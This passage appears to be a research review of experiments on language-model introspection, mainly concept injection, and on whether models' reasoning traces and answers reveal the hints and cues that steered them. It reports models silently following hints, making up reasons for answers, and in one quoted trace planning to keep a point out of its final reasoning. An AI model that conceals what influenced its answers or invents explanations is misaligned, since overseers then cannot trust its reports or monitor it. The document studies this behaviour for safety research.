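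## Planting a concept in a model and asking whether it notices

Aoki and colleagues asked models to change their own activations. An experimenter can also change the activations directly, leave the text as it is, and ask the model whether it notices anything. Lindsey (2026), in *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models*, tried this with Anthropic's Claude models and called the method concept injection. The researcher knows the internal state in advance because he put it there, and no user sees the replies. Researchers have since disputed what else could produce a correct reply.

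### How to inject a concept

To build a vector for "bread", Lindsey gave the model the prompt "Tell me about bread." and recorded its activations at one layer just before it would start to reply. He did the same for other words and subtracted their average:

v(bread) = h("Tell me about bread.") − mean of h("Tell me about w.") over other words w.

Whatever the prompts have in common cancels out, and the remainder represents the concept of bread. Adding enough of that remainder to the activations makes the model write about bread.

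A prompt then tells the model that a researcher can inject "thoughts" into its activations and will do so on some trials. It asks whether the model detects an injected thought and, if so, what the thought is about. From just before the question until the end of the reply, the program changes the activations at the chosen layer to

h + α · v(bread),

where α is the strength of the injection. The prompt is the same as in a trial without an injection. If α is too large, the replies become incoherent.

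Another model, Claude Sonnet 4, graded the replies. It counted a reply as a success only if the tested model reported an injected thought before mentioning the concept and then identified the concept correctly. The order matters because a model that has already written about the concept could infer the injection from its own text.

### Four criteria for introspective awareness

Lindsey requires four things of a model's description of its own state:

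1. Accuracy: the description is true.
2. Grounding: the description depends causally on the state, so a different state would have led to a different description. A model that calls itself "a transformer-based language model" because it learned the phrase in training is accurate but not grounded.
3. Internality: the state affects the description from inside the network, without a detour through text the model has already written.
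4. Metacognitive representation: the model represents the fact that it is in the state, and does so before or while it reports it. Suppose an injected vector for "love" makes the model complete "I am thinking about" with "love". The answer is right, but nothing in the model need have registered the state before the word came out.

Accuracy and grounding together make a report faithful, and internality is close to privileged access. Lindsey does not claim to have shown the fourth criterion directly, but he argues for it indirectly. The model has to answer "yes" or "no" before it names anything, and a tendency to say "bread" does not by itself produce a "yes", so some further step must turn the injected state into an answer.

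### What Claude models reported

Claude Opus 4 and 4.1 succeeded most often, on about 20% of trials at the best injection strength and layer, which was about two thirds of the way through the network. In 100 trials without an injection, none of the publicly released Claude models claimed to detect one. Only a "yes" from Opus 4.1 is therefore informative. If half of all trials contained an injection and every failure were a denial, 44% of its "no" answers would be wrong.

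Abstract nouns such as "justice" and "betrayal" were the easiest to detect. Random vectors had to be four times as strong as the usual injection before the model reported anything, and then only on 9 of 100 trials. The explanation in the prompt also mattered. When Lindsey left it out and asked only "Are you experiencing anything unusual?", injection raised the share of "yes" answers from 20% to 42%, but just two of 50 replies looked like introspection.

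In a second experiment, he injected an unrelated word while the model read a sentence. The model could repeat the sentence when asked, and it could often name the injected word when asked which word it was thinking about. The injection had therefore not simply made the model misread the sentence.

In a third experiment, Lindsey asked Claude what word came to mind on reading a sentence, then wrote Claude's answer himself, using an unrelated word such as "bread". When he asked whether Claude had meant to say it, Claude usually called it an accident. If he had injected the bread vector before the word, Claude more often claimed that it had meant to say "bread" and made up a reason. Injecting the vector after the word did not have this effect, so the answer depends on what the activations contained beforehand. Claude's claim that it had meant to say the word was grounded in its activations but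 false, because Lindsey had chosen the word.

Lindsey also told models either to think about aquariums or not to think about them while copying out an unrelated sentence. Their activations somewhat resembled the aquarium vector in both cases, and more closely when they were told to think about aquariums. Both prompts contain the word, and Lindsey accepts that this kind of control may not require introspection.

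### A general push towards "yes"

An injection might make a model more likely to say "yes" to anything. Lindsey checked this by asking unrelated questions whose answer is "no" and found no increase in "yes" answers. In *Detecting the Disturbance*, Hahami, Sinha and colleagues (2026) injected concepts into a much smaller model, Llama-3.1-8B, while it read a sentence, then compared its scores for "YES" and "NO". After they corrected for its usual preference for "NO", the model appeared to detect up to 97.3% of injections, but they found with the same check that a general shift toward "yes" explained the whole effect.

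The same injections had nearly the same effect on factual questions, such as whether humans can breathe underwater without equipment. At the setting with the best detection, they shifted the difference between the "YES" and "NO" scores towards "YES" by 3.19 on the question about injection and by 3.22 on the factual questions. Across 40 settings, the two shifts correlated at 0.999. The model's usual preference for "NO" was 3.96, so on average it would still have denied the injection.

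Hahami and colleagues then used a test in which a push towards "yes" would not help the model. They injected a concept into one of ten sentences and asked the 8-billion-parameter Llama model which one. It was right up to 88% of the time, compared with 10% for guessing. It could also tell which of two sentences had received the stronger injection, with up to 83% accuracy. Both abilities appeared only when the injection came in the first few layers. The model thus had usable information about the change, even though its answers to the yes-or-no question revealed none of it.

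Unrelated factual questions may also be too easy a control for larger models. Lederman and Mahowald (2026), in *Emergent Introspection in AI is Content-Agnostic*, repeated the experiment with two of the largest open models, Qwen3-235B and Llama 3.1 405B. Injection caused little general bias on simple questions. They then wrote control questions that closely resembled the original, such as whether the researcher had injected a thought into a different model. At many layers, Qwen answered "yes" to this question as often as to the one about itself. At one of the better settings, in 29% of trials it reported feeling as though it had hands, and in 16.3% it agreed that Donald Trump was injecting thoughts into a cow.

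At the settings where the question about another model drew few "yes" answers, all of these rates were lower than the rate for the model's own injection. Lederman and Mahowald conclude that the model really detects the injection at those settings, and that the prompt produces much of the apparent effect at others. Lindsey's controls do not rule out a similar bias in Claude's answers to strange questions about its own mind.

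### Detecting a change without knowing what it is

In the Claude experiments, a trial succeeded only if the model both detected the injection and named the concept. Lederman and Mahowald scored detection and naming separately for 821 concepts. Among coherent replies, Qwen reported an injection in up to 53.9% of trials, depending on the layer, but named the right concept in at most 13.9%. Llama reported an injection in up to 31.7% and named the right concept in at most 12.9%. Neither model reported an injection in trials without one (30 for Qwen and 50 for Llama).

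Qwen named a wrong concept in 4,733 cases, and in 74.8% of them it said "apple". "Apple" was also Llama's most frequent wrong guess, at 21.3%. The models' wrong guesses tended to be common, concrete and pleasant things, whatever concept the researchers had injected. If the models had partial access to that concept, their wrong guesses should resemble it, as when someone says "cake" for "bread".

Three further experiments separated detection from naming:

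- When the model's acknowledgement of the instructions was the concept word ("Bread.") instead of "Ok.", correct naming in Qwen rose by up to 17.7 percentage points and detection by up to 11.4. Naming gained more than detection at every layer in both models.
- When the injection stopped before Qwen began its reply, detection hardly changed, but Qwen mentioned the concept much less often if the injection was in the middle or late layers.
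- Wrong guesses came about 12 words into Qwen's reply. Correct ones came later, after as many as 43 words on average.

This suggests that the model first detects that something is unusual and guesses what it is. If the injection continues, it keeps making words related to the concept more likely, until in some trials the model produces the right one. Naming the concept is then an effect of the injection rather than a report about it. The "yes" can still be a faithful report that something has changed, but a developer who asked what had changed would usually get the answer "apple".

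### A prompt that does the work of an injection

Even when a model answers "yes", it may be detecting only that something is odd, not that its activations were altered. An experiment with only ordinary and injected trials can't distinguish the two, because "something altered my activations" and "something is odd here" are true on exactly the same trials. Singh and colleagues separated them with what they call the gaslight condition, in which they don't change the activations directly but include lines such as "You are obsessed with apples" in the prompt. A model that detects injections in particular should answer "no", and one that detects any oddity should answer "yes".

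In one version the models could answer only that there was an injection or that there was none. In another they could also blame the prompt. These are two of the results, in per cent of replies, leaving out the few invalid ones:

| Model | What the researchers did | Answered "nothing" | Answered "injection" | Answered "prompt" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 27B, two options | Nothing | 100.0 | 0.0 | – |
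| | Injection | 86.9 | 10.9 | – |
| | Gaslight prompt | 51.5 | 48.5 | – |
| Llama 3.1 70B, three options | Nothing | 66.1 | 11.7 | 22.3 |
| | Injection | 21.5 | 40.2 | 37.6 |
| | Gaslight prompt | 55.0 | 17.3 | 27.7 |

Gemma reported an injection more than four times as often after a gaslight prompt as after a real injection. Llama reported an injection more often after a real one (40.2%) than after a gaslight prompt (17.3%), but after real injections it named the prompt as the cause almost as often as it named an injection. Singh and colleagues conclude that a general sensitivity to irregularity is enough to explain the models' success.

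In the two-option test, the model may have chosen "injection" because it was the nearest answer available, since a prompt that repeats a concept a dozen times does in some sense put a thought into the model's "mind". The three-option test avoids this problem, but in 55% of its gaslight trials Llama reported that nothing had happened, even though the manipulation was visible in the prompt. Llama may not have understood the task, so its confusion about injections is weaker evidence than it seems. The main tests also used the injection layer that gave the best accuracy, which for Llama was layer 2 of 80. A change so close to the input may be hard to tell from a change in the input itself.

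### The demand for second-order computation

Singh and colleagues accept that detecting an injection requires privileged access, since the text contains no sign of it. Their second, stricter condition is that the report must come from a second-order computation, one that represents something about another of the model's representations, such as "my normal processing has been altered".

A system could detect injections very reliably without introspecting. For example, it could print "my activations were altered" whenever the length of an activation vector passes a threshold. Responding to its own activations isn't enough to make a model introspective, because every layer of a network takes earlier activations as its input. A model does this even when it classifies the sentiment of a review, which people don't consider introspection.

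Accuracy alone cannot show whether a model is monitoring its own processing or following the simple rule, because both can produce identical answers. Singh and colleagues acknowledge that even a model that passed their three-option test would not have met the condition. They suggest looking inside the model for a representation that responds to many kinds of abnormal processing and that other parts of the model use, for example to hedge an answer. The representation must also be distinguishable from its usual cue. If that cue is vector length, researchers could test long vectors without an injection and injections that leave the length unchanged.

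Lindsey's fourth criterion requires much the same thing, and he did not claim to have shown it. The disagreement is therefore partly about what "introspection" means. In the weaker sense, it means a self-report that draws on privileged access, and correct detection counts once researchers have ruled out a push towards "yes". Whether any model introspects in the stronger sense is still an open question.

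### Which parts of the network produce the report

In *Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness*, Macar, Yang and colleagues (2026), including Lindsey, studied how Gemma 3 27B detects an injected concept. They found that features in the later layers, which they call gates, produce the default answer that there is no injection. Features in earlier layers respond to the injection and suppress the gates. Similarly, in Claude 3.5 Haiku, recognising a familiar name suppresses a default refusal.

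They found these features by replacing parts of the model with a separately trained approximation, and they used another model to grade free-form replies. Zou, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *A Mechanistic Study of Language Model Introspection*, avoided both. They gave the model a prompt listing ten labelled words, injected a concept at one of the words or at none, and had the model answer with a label or "none". They read the answer from the scores for the first output token, so the model could not infer it from text it had already written.

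Averaged over six ways of labelling the words, the results were as follows:

| Model | Right position when there was an injection | "None" when there was not |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B | 54.5% | 89.4% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 44.3% | 62.8% |
| Gemma-3-12B | 66.0% | 87.8% |

Guessing among the ten positions would be right 10% of the time. These figures are for concepts that had already worked well in earlier trials, and they vary with the labels. When the digits were in random order, Llama reported a position in almost 87% of trials without an injection. The models scored below chance when injected with random vectors of the same length, so the size of the change cannot explain their success with concepts. They also did not pick out the position of a concept word that was written into the list without an injection. This is some evidence that the models were not just responding to anything odd in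 the input, though one unexpected word is much less odd than a gaslight prompt.

Zou and colleagues then looked for the attention heads responsible. Each head is a unit inside an attention module that fetches information from other positions. A group of 32 heads in the middle layers, 3 to 4% of the total, affects whether the model reports any position. When the researchers replaced these heads' outputs in a run with an injection with their outputs from a run without one, the model answered "none" more often. The reverse swap produced reports of injections that had not happened. One or two heads in a later layer help select which position the model reports. When the researchers gave the two groups outputs from injections at different positions, the answer usually matched the later heads' position. But when the middle-layer heads had outputs from a run without an injection, the model tended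 to answer "none" even though the later heads' outputs contained the position.

So detecting a change is partly separate from locating it. Lederman and Mahowald had found a similar split between detection and naming from behaviour alone. Zou and colleagues do not treat introspection and anomaly detection as mutually exclusive. In their view, detecting a change inside oneself is introspective access if the report is grounded and internal and does more than translate the change into words. The heads they found show that the report has an internal cause, but they do not meet the requirement for second-order computation, because heads that react to unusual activations could still be an elaborate version of the threshold rule.

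### A signal that fades before the answer

All these experiments measure what the model detected by its answer. *Latent Introspection* (Pearson-Vogel, Vanek and colleagues, 2026) shows that this can be misleading. The researchers injected a concept into Qwen2.5-Coder-32B, an open model with 64 layers, only while it processed a conversation's first exchange, whose wording was fixed. They then stopped the injection and asked whether the model detected an injected thought in its previous message. Models store some of the results they compute for earlier text, and their attention modules use these results when processing later text. When the question was asked, the stored results were the only remaining trace of the concept.

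The researchers began the model's reply with "The answer is" and measured the probability that the next word would be "yes". It was 0.2% without an injection and 0.3% with one. Anyone reading sampled replies would have seen "no" nearly every time and concluded that the model had no access to the injection.

The middle layers gave a different result. The researchers used a technique called the logit lens, which multiplies the vector at each layer by the matrix that the model normally applies only after the last layer. This gives the words the model would favour if it stopped there. A difference between injected and ordinary runs appeared around layer 48 and was largest around layers 58 to 62, where the probability of "yes" after an injection came close to 100%. It then dropped sharply in the last two or three layers. The evidence is the difference between the runs, because the matrix belongs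 to the last layer and a reading of nearly 100% earlier on does not mean that the model was nearly certain.

Lederman and Mahowald found the same pattern in their two larger models. In trials where the models denied an injection, the ratio of "yes" to "no" in the middle layers was often 10 to 1,000 times its usual value, and it fell again near the final layers. On ordinary questions whose answer is "no", injection lowered the ratio, so a general push towards "yes" does not explain the rise.

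Pearson-Vogel and colleagues also got the model to report injections more often by adding a document to the prompt. The document explained how earlier activations remain available to later computation and quoted the abstract of Lindsey's paper, but contained no information about the particular trial. With it, the probability of "yes" after an injection rose from 0.3% to 39.9%, while the probability without an injection rose only from 0.2% to 0.8%. Filler text of the same length, a cheerful text about gardening, and a history of human introspection helped much less with this question.

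Some of the 39.9% may not reflect detection. Injection barely affected answers to plain factual questions, and random noise of the same size had almost no effect. But on questions the model often gets wrong, such as whether snakes have eyelids, injection moved the probability of "yes" by up to 25.8 percentage points. Part of injection's effect may be to shift any answer the model is unsure of.

The researchers could often recover which of nine concepts they had injected, which is a better sign of specific information. They gave the model a numbered list of the concepts in shuffled order and measured its preference among the numbers. With the document, this conveyed 1.05 bits of information, about the same as narrowing nine options to four. Without it, the figure was 0.61 bits. The best of all 24 prompts reached 1.66 bits, even though detection under that prompt was at chance. With the same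 prompt, the model identified "programming" 99.9% of the time but never identified "cats" or "bread". Lederman and Mahowald argue that such results show only that the effects of an injection persist, not that the model recognises them, and Pearson-Vogel and colleagues accept this.

The effect of the document differed between models. Accuracy here is the average of the rates of correct "yes" and correct "no" answers, so chance is 50%:

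| Model | Without the document | With the document |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Coder-32B | 50.1% | 69.6% |
| Qwen2.5-72B | 55% | 88.6% |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 75.2% | 37.9% |

Qwen2.5-72B is the model that almost never reported an injection when Singh and colleagues tested it, so their null result may reflect the prompt more than the model. The smaller Qwen also did well, at 84%, when it was given the document and told, falsely, that the researchers had retrained its weights towards a concept. It evidently could not tell one kind of intervention from another, which fits the argument about general anomaly detection. It reached 84% again when asked only whether some concept seemed "particularly salient", but a model could answer that from the concept's lingering effect without recognising anything about its own state.

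Nobody has established what weakens the signal in the last layers. Pearson-Vogel and colleagues suggest that training on human feedback may discourage models from claiming unusual abilities, that models learn from ordinary text that AI systems do not introspect, or that they default to "no" when a question is very unfamiliar. The best evidence so far supports the first explanation. When Macar and colleagues removed directions linked to refusals from Gemma's activations, detection rose from 10.8% to 63.8%, and false positives rose from 0% to 7.3%. But they also found no detection in models that had not had this training, and Lindsey found the same with early versions of Claude. The training that teaches a model to deny injections therefore also seems necessary for detecting them reliably.

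A model's denial is weak evidence that the state is absent if you have only the text, because giving the model a paragraph of background reading changed its answer a great deal while the injection stayed the same. Developers and researchers who can read the token probabilities or activations can judge this better, but they also need runs without an injection for comparison.

### The dispute in late 2026

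In *A Closer Look at Language Model Introspection* (November 2026), Rubin, Timmel and colleagues examined how much a correct report would show even if it were genuine. They used OLMo 3 32B, a model whose developers released versions from every stage of training. They altered the activations for one of nine sentences and asked the model which one. They also trained a linear probe to identify the altered sentence from the model's activations just before it answered.

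| Stage of training | Probe | Model's own answer |
|---|---|---|
| Before training | 37.2% | – |
| After 8.4 billion tokens | 98.3% | 11.1% (chance) |
| Released base model | 99.1% | 89.6% |

The location was easy to read from the activations long before the model could report it, and partly readable even before training, when the weights were random. In another test, a probe on untrained networks could still find the altered sentence above chance after 256 further tokens of text. Rubin and colleagues conclude that the network's architecture alone spreads traces of such a change, and that a model can succeed by picking up an obvious trace without any general ability to inspect its computation. They used a very strong injection, four times the typical length of an activation vector, at layer 0, which gave the best answers. With the same strength at layer 6, the released model was right only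 37.7% of the time. A probe's success also does not show that the model uses the same trace.

Their point about generality matters most for the uses people have in mind, such as asking a model why it gave an answer. Gurnee, Sofroniew and colleagues (2026) report in *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* that a model can put into words only a small part of what it represents, and that a much larger amount of its processing is automatic. A model that can report an injected concept may still have no access to the steps that led to its last answer.

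Replications have not agreed. A forum post, *Emergent introspection does not replicate on Llama 3.1 405B*, reports a null result and suggests that the original result depends on Anthropic's training of the Claude character. But Lederman and Mahowald searched over many layers and strengths and found that the same model detected the planted concept and sometimes named it correctly, so that explanation is probably too simple.

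In December's *LLM Introspection*, Shiller (2026) reran existing experiments on a wide range of models and tested explanations other than introspection. He also examined how far models deny injections because they have learned that AIs have no mental states. He calls the results "fairly messy" and finds that other factors can account for much of what looks like introspection, though he does not consider the question closed. The most promising candidates for introspection are the leading companies' own models, but outsiders cannot inject concepts into them. Since open models show similar behaviour that has simpler explanations, Shiller argues that researchers with access to the companies' models must now show that theirs are different.

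## Hints that appear in the reasoning but not in the answer

Outsiders can still test the leading companies' models by adding something to a prompt that changes the answer and checking whether the model mentions it. Most such experiments use multiple-choice questions and a hint that points to a wrong option. Researchers ask each question once without the hint and once with it. If the answer switches to the hinted option, they conclude that the hint caused the switch and look for any mention of the hint in the model's text. The internal state here is the hint's influence on the answer, which researchers infer by comparing the two answers, without relying on the model's account.

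The method goes back to *Language Models Don't Always Say What They Think* by Turpin and colleagues (2023). They tested models prompted to reason step by step. Some prompts attributed an answer to an authority, and others contained worked examples whose correct answers followed a pattern. The models' answers shifted towards the suggested options, but their explanations did not mention the suggestion. A critical commentary, *the case for CoT unfaithfulness is overstated*, accepts that this refutes the simplest picture, in which the question shapes the reasoning and the reasoning alone determines the answer.

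*Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (Chen et al., 2025) applied the test to models trained to reason. According to *Lie to Me* (Young, 2026), Claude 3.7 Sonnet acknowledged the hints that changed its answer 25% of the time in that test, and DeepSeek-R1 39% of the time. Traces that left out the hint were longer than those that mentioned it, so brevity does not explain the omissions. Further training with rewards made models use hints more often, but they still mentioned the hints less than 2% of the time.

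### The judge affects the result

Young repeated the experiment with 12 open models, 498 questions and six hints. Five of the hints were in words: a claim that a Stanford professor had chosen the wrong option, a claim that the model had chosen it in an earlier conversation, an answer key in the question's metadata, a description of what the automatic grader expected, and an answer supposedly obtained by unauthorised access. These five changed 10,276 answers. The sixth hint only moved the wrong option to first place, and it changed few answers.

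Claude Sonnet 4 judged that the traces acknowledged the hint in 69.7% of these cases. A second method, which searched for keywords and passed unclear cases to a panel of three models, put the figure at 82.6%. The two methods disagreed most about the professor:

| Hint | Acknowledged, according to Claude Sonnet 4 | Acknowledged, according to keywords and panel |
|---|---|---|
| Model's earlier answer | 35.5% | 68.6% |
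| Professor's opinion | 53.9% | 97.3% |
| Answer key in metadata | 69.9% | 60.4% |
| What the grader expects | 77.7% | 80.6% |
| Unauthorised access | 79.4% | 88.4% |

A trace passed the keyword search if it mentioned the professor, whereas Claude judged whether the reasoning depended on the professor's opinion. A trace that mentions the professor but gives other reasons for choosing the same option can pass the keyword search and fail Claude's test.

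The wording of the hint also matters. DeepSeek-R1 acknowledged 74.8% of hints in Young's study, almost twice the rate that Chen and colleagues found. Young suggests that the new hints were more explicit, the judge was more lenient, and the model may have changed. *Unspoken Hints* (2025) reports the opposite order for two kinds of hint, with models acknowledging leaked answers 1 to 3% of the time and appeals to please the user 17 to 47% of the time. A single acknowledgement rate therefore cannot be taken as a fixed property of a model.

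### Comparing the trace with the answer

A reasoning model produces two texts, and many products show the user only the answer. In the same month, Young (2026), in *Why Models Know But Don't Say*, searched the traces and answers from the 12 models separately for words related to the hint. The analysis covers 10,506 cases in which the model chose the hinted option:

| | Answer mentions the hint | Answer omits the hint |
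|---|---|---|
| **Trace mentions the hint** | 3,402 (32.4%) | 5,820 (55.4%) |
| **Trace omits the hint** | 48 (0.5%) | 1,236 (11.8%) |

The paper does not describe a comparison with answers given without the hint, so its counts may include cases where the model would have picked the hinted option anyway. There are probably few of these, because for each hint in words, the number of cases is within 1% of the number in *Lie to Me*, which did make that comparison.

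The answers contain no sign of the hint in 67% of cases, compared with 12% for the traces. A keyword appears only in the trace in 5,820 cases and only in the answer in 48. A large difference is expected, because 88% of all traces contain a keyword and only 33% of answers do. With those totals, there would be 6,194 trace-only cases and 422 answer-only cases even if the two texts were unrelated. The small number of answer-only cases is more informative, because it shows that when an answer mentioned the hint, the trace almost always did too.

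These figures depend on short keyword lists, which can miss real mentions of a hint. For the unauthorised-access hint, the words were "unauthorized", "stolen", "leaked" and "confidential". One model's answer justified option D "as indicated by the provided answer key", which discloses the source but contains none of these words. The lists can also produce false matches. The earlier-answer list includes "consistent", which could turn up in any discussion of evidence, and the metadata list includes "source". False matches are more likely in a trace of several thousand words than in a short answer, so they probably inflate the trace-only count. Even a correct match shows only that the model mentioned the hint, not that it acknowledged being influenced by it.

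### Short answers and invented reasons

Many of the answers that omit the hint contain no explanation at all. On an anatomy question, Step-3.5-Flash worked out in its trace that option A was correct, noted that the answer key gave C, and chose C. Its visible answer was just "C". Young read more than 60 cases and found this to be the most common pattern among the models that often omitted the hint. The prompt asked for exactly one answer, so a single letter is a reasonable reply and not evidence of concealment. A keyword appeared in 93.0% of GPT-OSS-120B's traces and in none of its 819 answers, but a model that replies with only a letter would produce the same result.

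Researchers would need to ask for an explanation in the answer, and count only the replies that give one, to separate brevity from a tendency to leave out the hint. The paper does not report such a count, but it has examples that brevity cannot explain. On a question about catheters in diabetic patients, DeepSeek-R1's trace contained an argument for option B. Its answer gave an argument for the hinted option D, based on diluted urine, that did not appear in the trace. GPT-OSS-120B wrote in one trace, "I will not explicitly state 'D is false' in the final reasoning".

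The trace-only share varied widely between models. It was 94.7% for Step-3.5-Flash, although 27% of that model's outputs hit a length limit that could have cut off part of the answer. It was 23.7% for DeepSeek-R1 and 19.6% for Qwen3.5-27B, and both models often told the user that they were following the hint. Young suspects that training on correct answers alone leads models to write answers that don't explain how they reached them, but did not test this.

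### Asking models to disclose hints

If models leave out hints by default, a developer could instruct them to report any they find. Mehta (2026), in *Can We Trust AI Explanations?*, tested this instruction in 9,154 trials with 11 models, including GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4 and Gemini 3 Flash. The models had to think step by step in their reply, and the questions contained a hint pointing to a wrong option.

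Without further instructions, the models mentioned the hint in 20.7% of trials. GPT-5.2 did so in 2.0% and Claude Sonnet 4.5 in 48.5%. These figures include trials in which the hint did not change the answer. For example, Claude Sonnet 4.5 correctly explained what GDP stands for and ignored a tag that marked another option as verified. Leaving out a hint that made no difference does not misrepresent the reasoning, though it may matter to a developer who wants to know about attempts to influence the model. Such omissions are common. *Measuring Chain-of-Thought Monitorability Through Faithfulness and Verbosity* reports that models kept their correct answer in 67 to 76% of cases, and that many did not mention the hint.

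Mehta then asked the models whether they had noticed any hints and whether the hints had influenced them. Without further instructions, they confirmed noticing a hint in 99.4% of the trials, which Mehta interprets as evidence of deliberate omission. But the question with the hint was still in the conversation, so a model could have found the hint by rereading the question, even if it hadn't noticed it earlier. The paper's figures are also inconsistent. It lists 317 trials in which a model followed a hint without mentioning it and then denied noticing it, but the reported confirmation rates allow for only about 33 denials.

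Telling the models that someone was monitoring their reasoning raised how often they mentioned the hints only from 20.7% to 21.8%, a difference that could be due to chance. Instructing them to check for hints and state what they found raised the rate to 100%. But when the questions contained no hint, models given the same instruction reported hints in 150 of 220 trials (68.2%). For example, when asked to name the largest mammal, Claude Opus 4 reported "several potential hints", including that the blue whale was a well-known answer.

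The true rate of false reports may be lower. The program that detected reports looked for words such as "hint" and "notice", so it would have counted "I notice no hints" as a report, and nobody checked its results by hand.

Even a much lower rate would be a problem for any rule that requires disclosure. Suppose that 50 of 1,000 prompts contain a hint and a model reports all 50, but also reports hints in 68.2% of the other 950 prompts. It would make 648 false reports, and only 7% of its reports would be true. Since 5% of all the prompts contain a hint, the reports would add almost no information. A developer who rewarded disclosures in training without checking them would also reward the false ones. A high disclosure rate is therefore good evidence only if the model also stays silent when there is nothing to disclose. The same is true of disclosures in a separate confession, and it is why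 the concept-injection experiments needed trials without an injection.

Telling models to report hints may also have made them less accurate and more likely to choose the hinted option. In a further test, accuracy fell from 43.6% to 27.7% with the instruction, and the share of answers that matched the hint rose from 29.5% to 53.2%. Mehta suggests that writing about a hint makes it more prominent. But the questions were not matched across conditions, so some of the difference could come from harder questions.

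### Inserting reasoning into the trace

In the experiments described so far, the hint was in the prompt, where the user could see it. Hao, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Reasoning Traces Shape Outputs but Models Won’t Say So*, wrote it into the model's reasoning trace instead. For example, they asked for the five greatest scientists of the 20th century, a list that almost always included Albert Einstein. They then started the trace with a reason to leave him out and let the model continue as if it had written that reason itself.

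The plausible reason was that pseudo-scientific groups had misused Einstein's name, and the extreme one was that he was human and the model hated humans. After the model gave its list, the researchers asked why it hadn't mentioned Einstein. They counted a disclosure only if the model gave the inserted reason and presented it as its own, so the rates below are minimum estimates. Each figure covers 50 lists, with 100 samples of each.

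| Model | Expected name in list, nothing inserted | Expected name in list, extreme reason | Reason disclosed, extreme | Expected name in list, plausible reason | Reason disclosed, plausible |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1 | 99.7% | 26.4% | 5.1% | 43.6% | 35.3% |
| Qwen3-235B | 99.8% | 8.1% | 17.9% | 7.1% | 70.9% |
| Qwen3-8B | 99.6% | 7.8% | 1.0% | 13.9% | 14.2% |

The trace clearly influenced the answer. On average, the models did not disclose the extreme reason in 92% of follow-ups, although the figure for Qwen3-235B was 82%. They gave other explanations instead, such as wanting a diversity of fields. These are confabulations, because the researchers know what removed Einstein from the list.

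The paper is unclear about whether the follow-up question was also put to models that had kept the expected name. If it was, DeepSeek-R1's disclosure rate among the lists that left the name out could be as high as 63% for plausible reasons, but still only 7% for extreme ones.

To check that their method could detect disclosures, Hao and colleagues inserted a true reason, such as that Isaac Newton did not live in the 20th century. The models gave this reason more than 95% of the time. This shows that the judge recognises a disclosure, but not that the models used the trace, since anyone can work out why Newton is missing. The results for plausible reasons are better evidence that the models could use the trace, because Qwen3-235B is very unlikely to have guessed so many of the inserted reasons.

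Training also discourages chat models from writing text like the extreme reason, which alone might explain why they avoided repeating it. When the researchers replaced hatred of humans with a wish to deceive humans, disclosure remained between 2.8% and 19.6%. That rules out an explanation specific to hate speech, but training also discourages models from expressing a wish to deceive people. The results suggest that disclosure depends on how acceptable the reason is, a serious weakness if developers want to use self-reports to find unacceptable ones.

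The researchers also measured Qwen3-8B's activations just before it began its explanation, along a direction associated with flattering or agreeing with the user. The average was −0.29 when the model went on to disclose the extreme reason and +0.25 when it did not. But Qwen3-8B disclosed the reason so rarely that the −0.29 average is based on few cases, and the researchers did not test whether changing the activations would make the model disclose it.

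### Is an incomplete trace unfaithful?

Zaman and Srivastava (2025), in *Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?*, object to treating every omission as unfaithful. A trace compresses a large computation into a few sentences, so it has to leave things out. It may accurately describe part of what led to the answer without mentioning the hint.

To test whether reasoning that does not mention the hint still affects the answer, the researchers gave the model such traces together with the original question, without the hint. In three small models, traces influenced by the professor hint made the hinted option more likely than the original traces did. Part of the hint's influence therefore passed through the reasoning, even though it never mentioned the hint. A reader of such a trace can follow the argument but cannot see why the model argued for that option.

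Zaman and Srivastava also sampled many traces for each question and calculated the chance that at least one of k traces mentions the hint. For the professor hint, the chance reached almost 0.9 with 16 traces in Gemma 3 4B but stayed below 0.5 in the two Llama models. For the metadata hint, more samples made little difference in any of the three models. They conclude that much apparent unfaithfulness is incompleteness. But if a model mentions the hint in 13% of its traces, the chance of at least one mention in 16 is 1 − 0.87¹⁶ ≈ 0.89. A user normally gets one trace, which would leave out the hint 87% of the time.

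Whether an omission matters depends on what the trace is for. The evaluation organisation METR argues in *CoT May Be Highly Informative Despite "Unfaithfulness"* (2025) that developers need enough information to monitor a model, not a complete account of its thinking. It recommends treating the trace as a scratchpad that models use for tasks requiring memory or planning. On this view, a model can follow a simple hint without writing anything about it, but must write down its work when a hint requires calculation. Dhoot found this pattern in 11 models from six families. The rate at which they silently followed hints was well above the baseline for simple hints, but close to it for hints that required computation. Traces may therefore be more reliable for complicated reasoning than the usual hint experiments suggest, because the hints in those experiments give the answer directly.

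For simple hints, a model's activations may be a better source of information than its reasoning trace. *Knowledge Knows, Verbalization Tells* (2026) cites an experiment by Mirtaheri and Belkin in which probes on the activations predicted whether a model would use a hint. Probes applied before the model had written any of its trace did as well as another model that read the whole trace, and probes applied after the trace did better. The activations therefore contained information about the hint's effect, whether or not the model put it into words.

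### Cues that arrive through tools

Newer models often work as agents that read emails, notes and search results, so a cue can come from somewhere other than the user's message. In *Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness of Reasoning Models Varies with Where and How Preference Cues*, Gema, Rajani and colleagues (2026) tested 15 open models in August 2026, including DeepSeek V4 Pro and Kimi K2.6. The cues revealed a user's preference, such as liberal or conservative politics. The model then had to answer a question where that preference might matter, such as one about a county board's vote on resettling Afghan refugees.

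The researchers placed the same cue either in the user's message or in a tool's output. The cue either stated the preference or consisted of raw material, such as emails, from which the model had to infer it. They checked whether the trace recorded a decision to adapt the answer to the preference, a stricter test than whether it mentioned the cue. In all 15 models, traces recorded the decision less often when the cue came from a tool and less often when the model had to infer the preference. Answers that followed the preference without such a record were 3 to 21 percentage points more common when the cue came from a tool than when it came from the user.

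Asking the models to attribute relevant information to its source reduced this gap in seven models and widened it in four. In four of the seven, the gap shrank mainly because the models more often adapted to cues in the user's message without recording it, so the instruction had not made their reasoning traces more informative. Telling the models that a monitoring system would review their reasoning changed the gap by at most seven points in either direction. As in Mehta's experiment, telling a model who would read its text did not reliably make the text more complete. Longer reasoning reduced unrecorded adaptation in the GPT-OSS models but not in DeepSeek V4 Pro.

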